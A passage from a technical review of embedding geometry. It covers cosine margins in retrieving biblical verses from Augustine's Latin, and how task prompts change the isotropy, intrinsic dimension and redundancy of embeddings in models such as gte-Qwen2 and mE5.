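| Correct verse in the top ten | 56% | 75% | 60% |

The margin is the average cosine of true sentence-verse pairs minus that of random pairs, divided by the standard deviation of the random pairs' cosines. Contrastive training moved true pairs further apart but random pairs much more so, and the margin nearly doubled. Denoising brought true pairs closer together only because it brought all pairs closer together. The paper concludes that retrieval depends on relative closeness, and that isotropy helps only if it widens the gap between related and unrelated pairs.

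The margin matters so much because the collection is large. If random cosines followed a normal distribution, the highest of 37,227 would typically lie about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. A true pair with a margin of 3.1 would usually score below some unrelated verse, whereas one with a margin of 6.0 would score above them all. The margins of individual pairs vary widely around their average, which is why LaBerta still finds many verses and the contrastive encoder misses many.

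The margin seems to have grown mostly because random cosines vary less, which is what happens when embeddings use their dimensions more evenly. Removing an equal offset from every embedding would stretch all the cosines by the same factor, so the gap and the standard deviation would grow together and the margin would stay the same. The gap grew from about 0.21 to 0.31, only slightly more than the smaller offset would produce by itself. But the standard deviation implied by the margins fell from about 0.07 to 0.05, whereas stretching alone would have raised it to 0.09. These estimates rest on rounded figures, and they can't show whether the training evened out the variance directly or by reducing the influence of uninformative words.

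Across eight encoders, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of sentences for which the encoder ranked the correct verse first, compared with −0.62 for the average cosine. Two of the encoders had the same average cosine, 0.60, but ranked the correct verse first for 30 and 48 percent of the sentences. The paper acknowledges that eight encoders are too few for precise correlations. The gain from contrastive training is better supported. It was 19 points, while the standard deviation between training runs was about 3 points, and an encoder trained on *De Trinitate* did as well on another work by Augustine as one trained on that other work.

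The denoising encoder was the most anisotropic of the three Latin encoders, but it was the best at a related task, deciding whether a sentence contains any biblical material. Each sentence is scored by its highest cosine with any verse. A sentence with biblical material scored higher than one without in 90 percent of comparisons after denoising, 87 percent after contrastive training and 82 percent with LaBerta. This task doesn't require the encoder to separate one verse from another, because the highest cosine can reflect a general resemblance to biblical language. Denoising also had far more training text, and its result fell to 62 percent with only 5,000 sentences.

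### Prompts that change the geometry

Many recent embedding models accept an instruction that names the task, so one model can produce differently shaped embeddings of the same text. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* measures how much the shape changes across 10,000 Wikipedia passages. It reports the embeddings' IsoScore and intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many dimensions the embeddings occupy locally, calculated from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours.

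The table shows two of the models, gte-Qwen2 (7.6 billion parameters, 3,584 dimensions) and mE5-large-inst (560 million parameters, 1,024 dimensions). The effective number of dimensions can be calculated from the IsoScore.

| Prompt for | gte-Qwen2: IsoScore | Effective dimensions | Intrinsic dimension | mE5: IsoScore | Effective dimensions | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.005 | 20 | 22 | 0.019 | 21 | 22 |
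| Clustering | 0.006 | 22 | 11 | 0.041 | 42 | 17 |
| Search queries | 0.078 | 280 | 32 | 0.175 | 180 | 37 |
| STS | 0.078 | 282 | 38 | 0.140 | 144 | 35 |

gte-Qwen2 concentrates its variance in about 20 dimensions when given a classification prompt, but spreads it over about 280 when given an STS prompt. Two other large models, E5-mistral and SFR-Embedding-2, show the same broad pattern. The difference is smaller in Nomic, a smaller model that takes a short prefix instead of an instruction. IsoScore ignores the mean, so an offset introduced by the prompt's wording can't explain these differences.

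The researchers then deleted dimensions and measured the loss on standard benchmarks. Keeping only the first quarter of them made almost no difference in any type of task. With more drastic cuts, the tasks diverged:

- In classification, gte-Qwen2 lost very little with 8 dimensions. With just 2, it scored 76.34, still above the 75.69 of E5-large with all 1,024.
- In clustering, gte-Qwen2 lost only 0.8 points when cut to 128 dimensions.
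- In retrieval, gte-Qwen2 lost about 1.5 points when cut to 512 dimensions, and scores fell steadily with further cuts. STS followed a similar course.

Choosing the dimensions at random or reducing them with PCA gave similar trends, so the order of the dimensions isn't responsible. Most of the classification tasks have two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and one direction can be enough to separate them. A model that has learned to follow a classification prompt can therefore discard most other differences between texts. Retrieval and STS may depend on any of those differences, which would explain why their embeddings need more dimensions. But E5-large, which takes no task instruction, lost about 13 points in clustering when cut to 128 dimensions, so the redundancy depends on how a model represents the task, not only on the task itself.

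The larger models generally had lower IsoScores, but they don't necessarily use fewer dimensions, because IsoScore measures the share of available dimensions in use and larger models have more available. E5-large's IsoScore of 0.20 for queries corresponds to about 208 effective dimensions, fewer than the 280 that gte-Qwen2 uses with an IsoScore of 0.078.

The same measurements provide rare evidence of how contrastive training affects the variance that remains once the common offset is removed. The IsoScore is 0.019 (about 20 effective dimensions) for the first-token vector of BERT-large and 0.161 (about 166) for unsupervised SimCSE trained from the same network. Contrastive training therefore did more than remove the offset. But averaging BERT-large's token vectors gives about 100 effective dimensions without any training, so part of the difference depends on which BERT embedding is the starting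 point.
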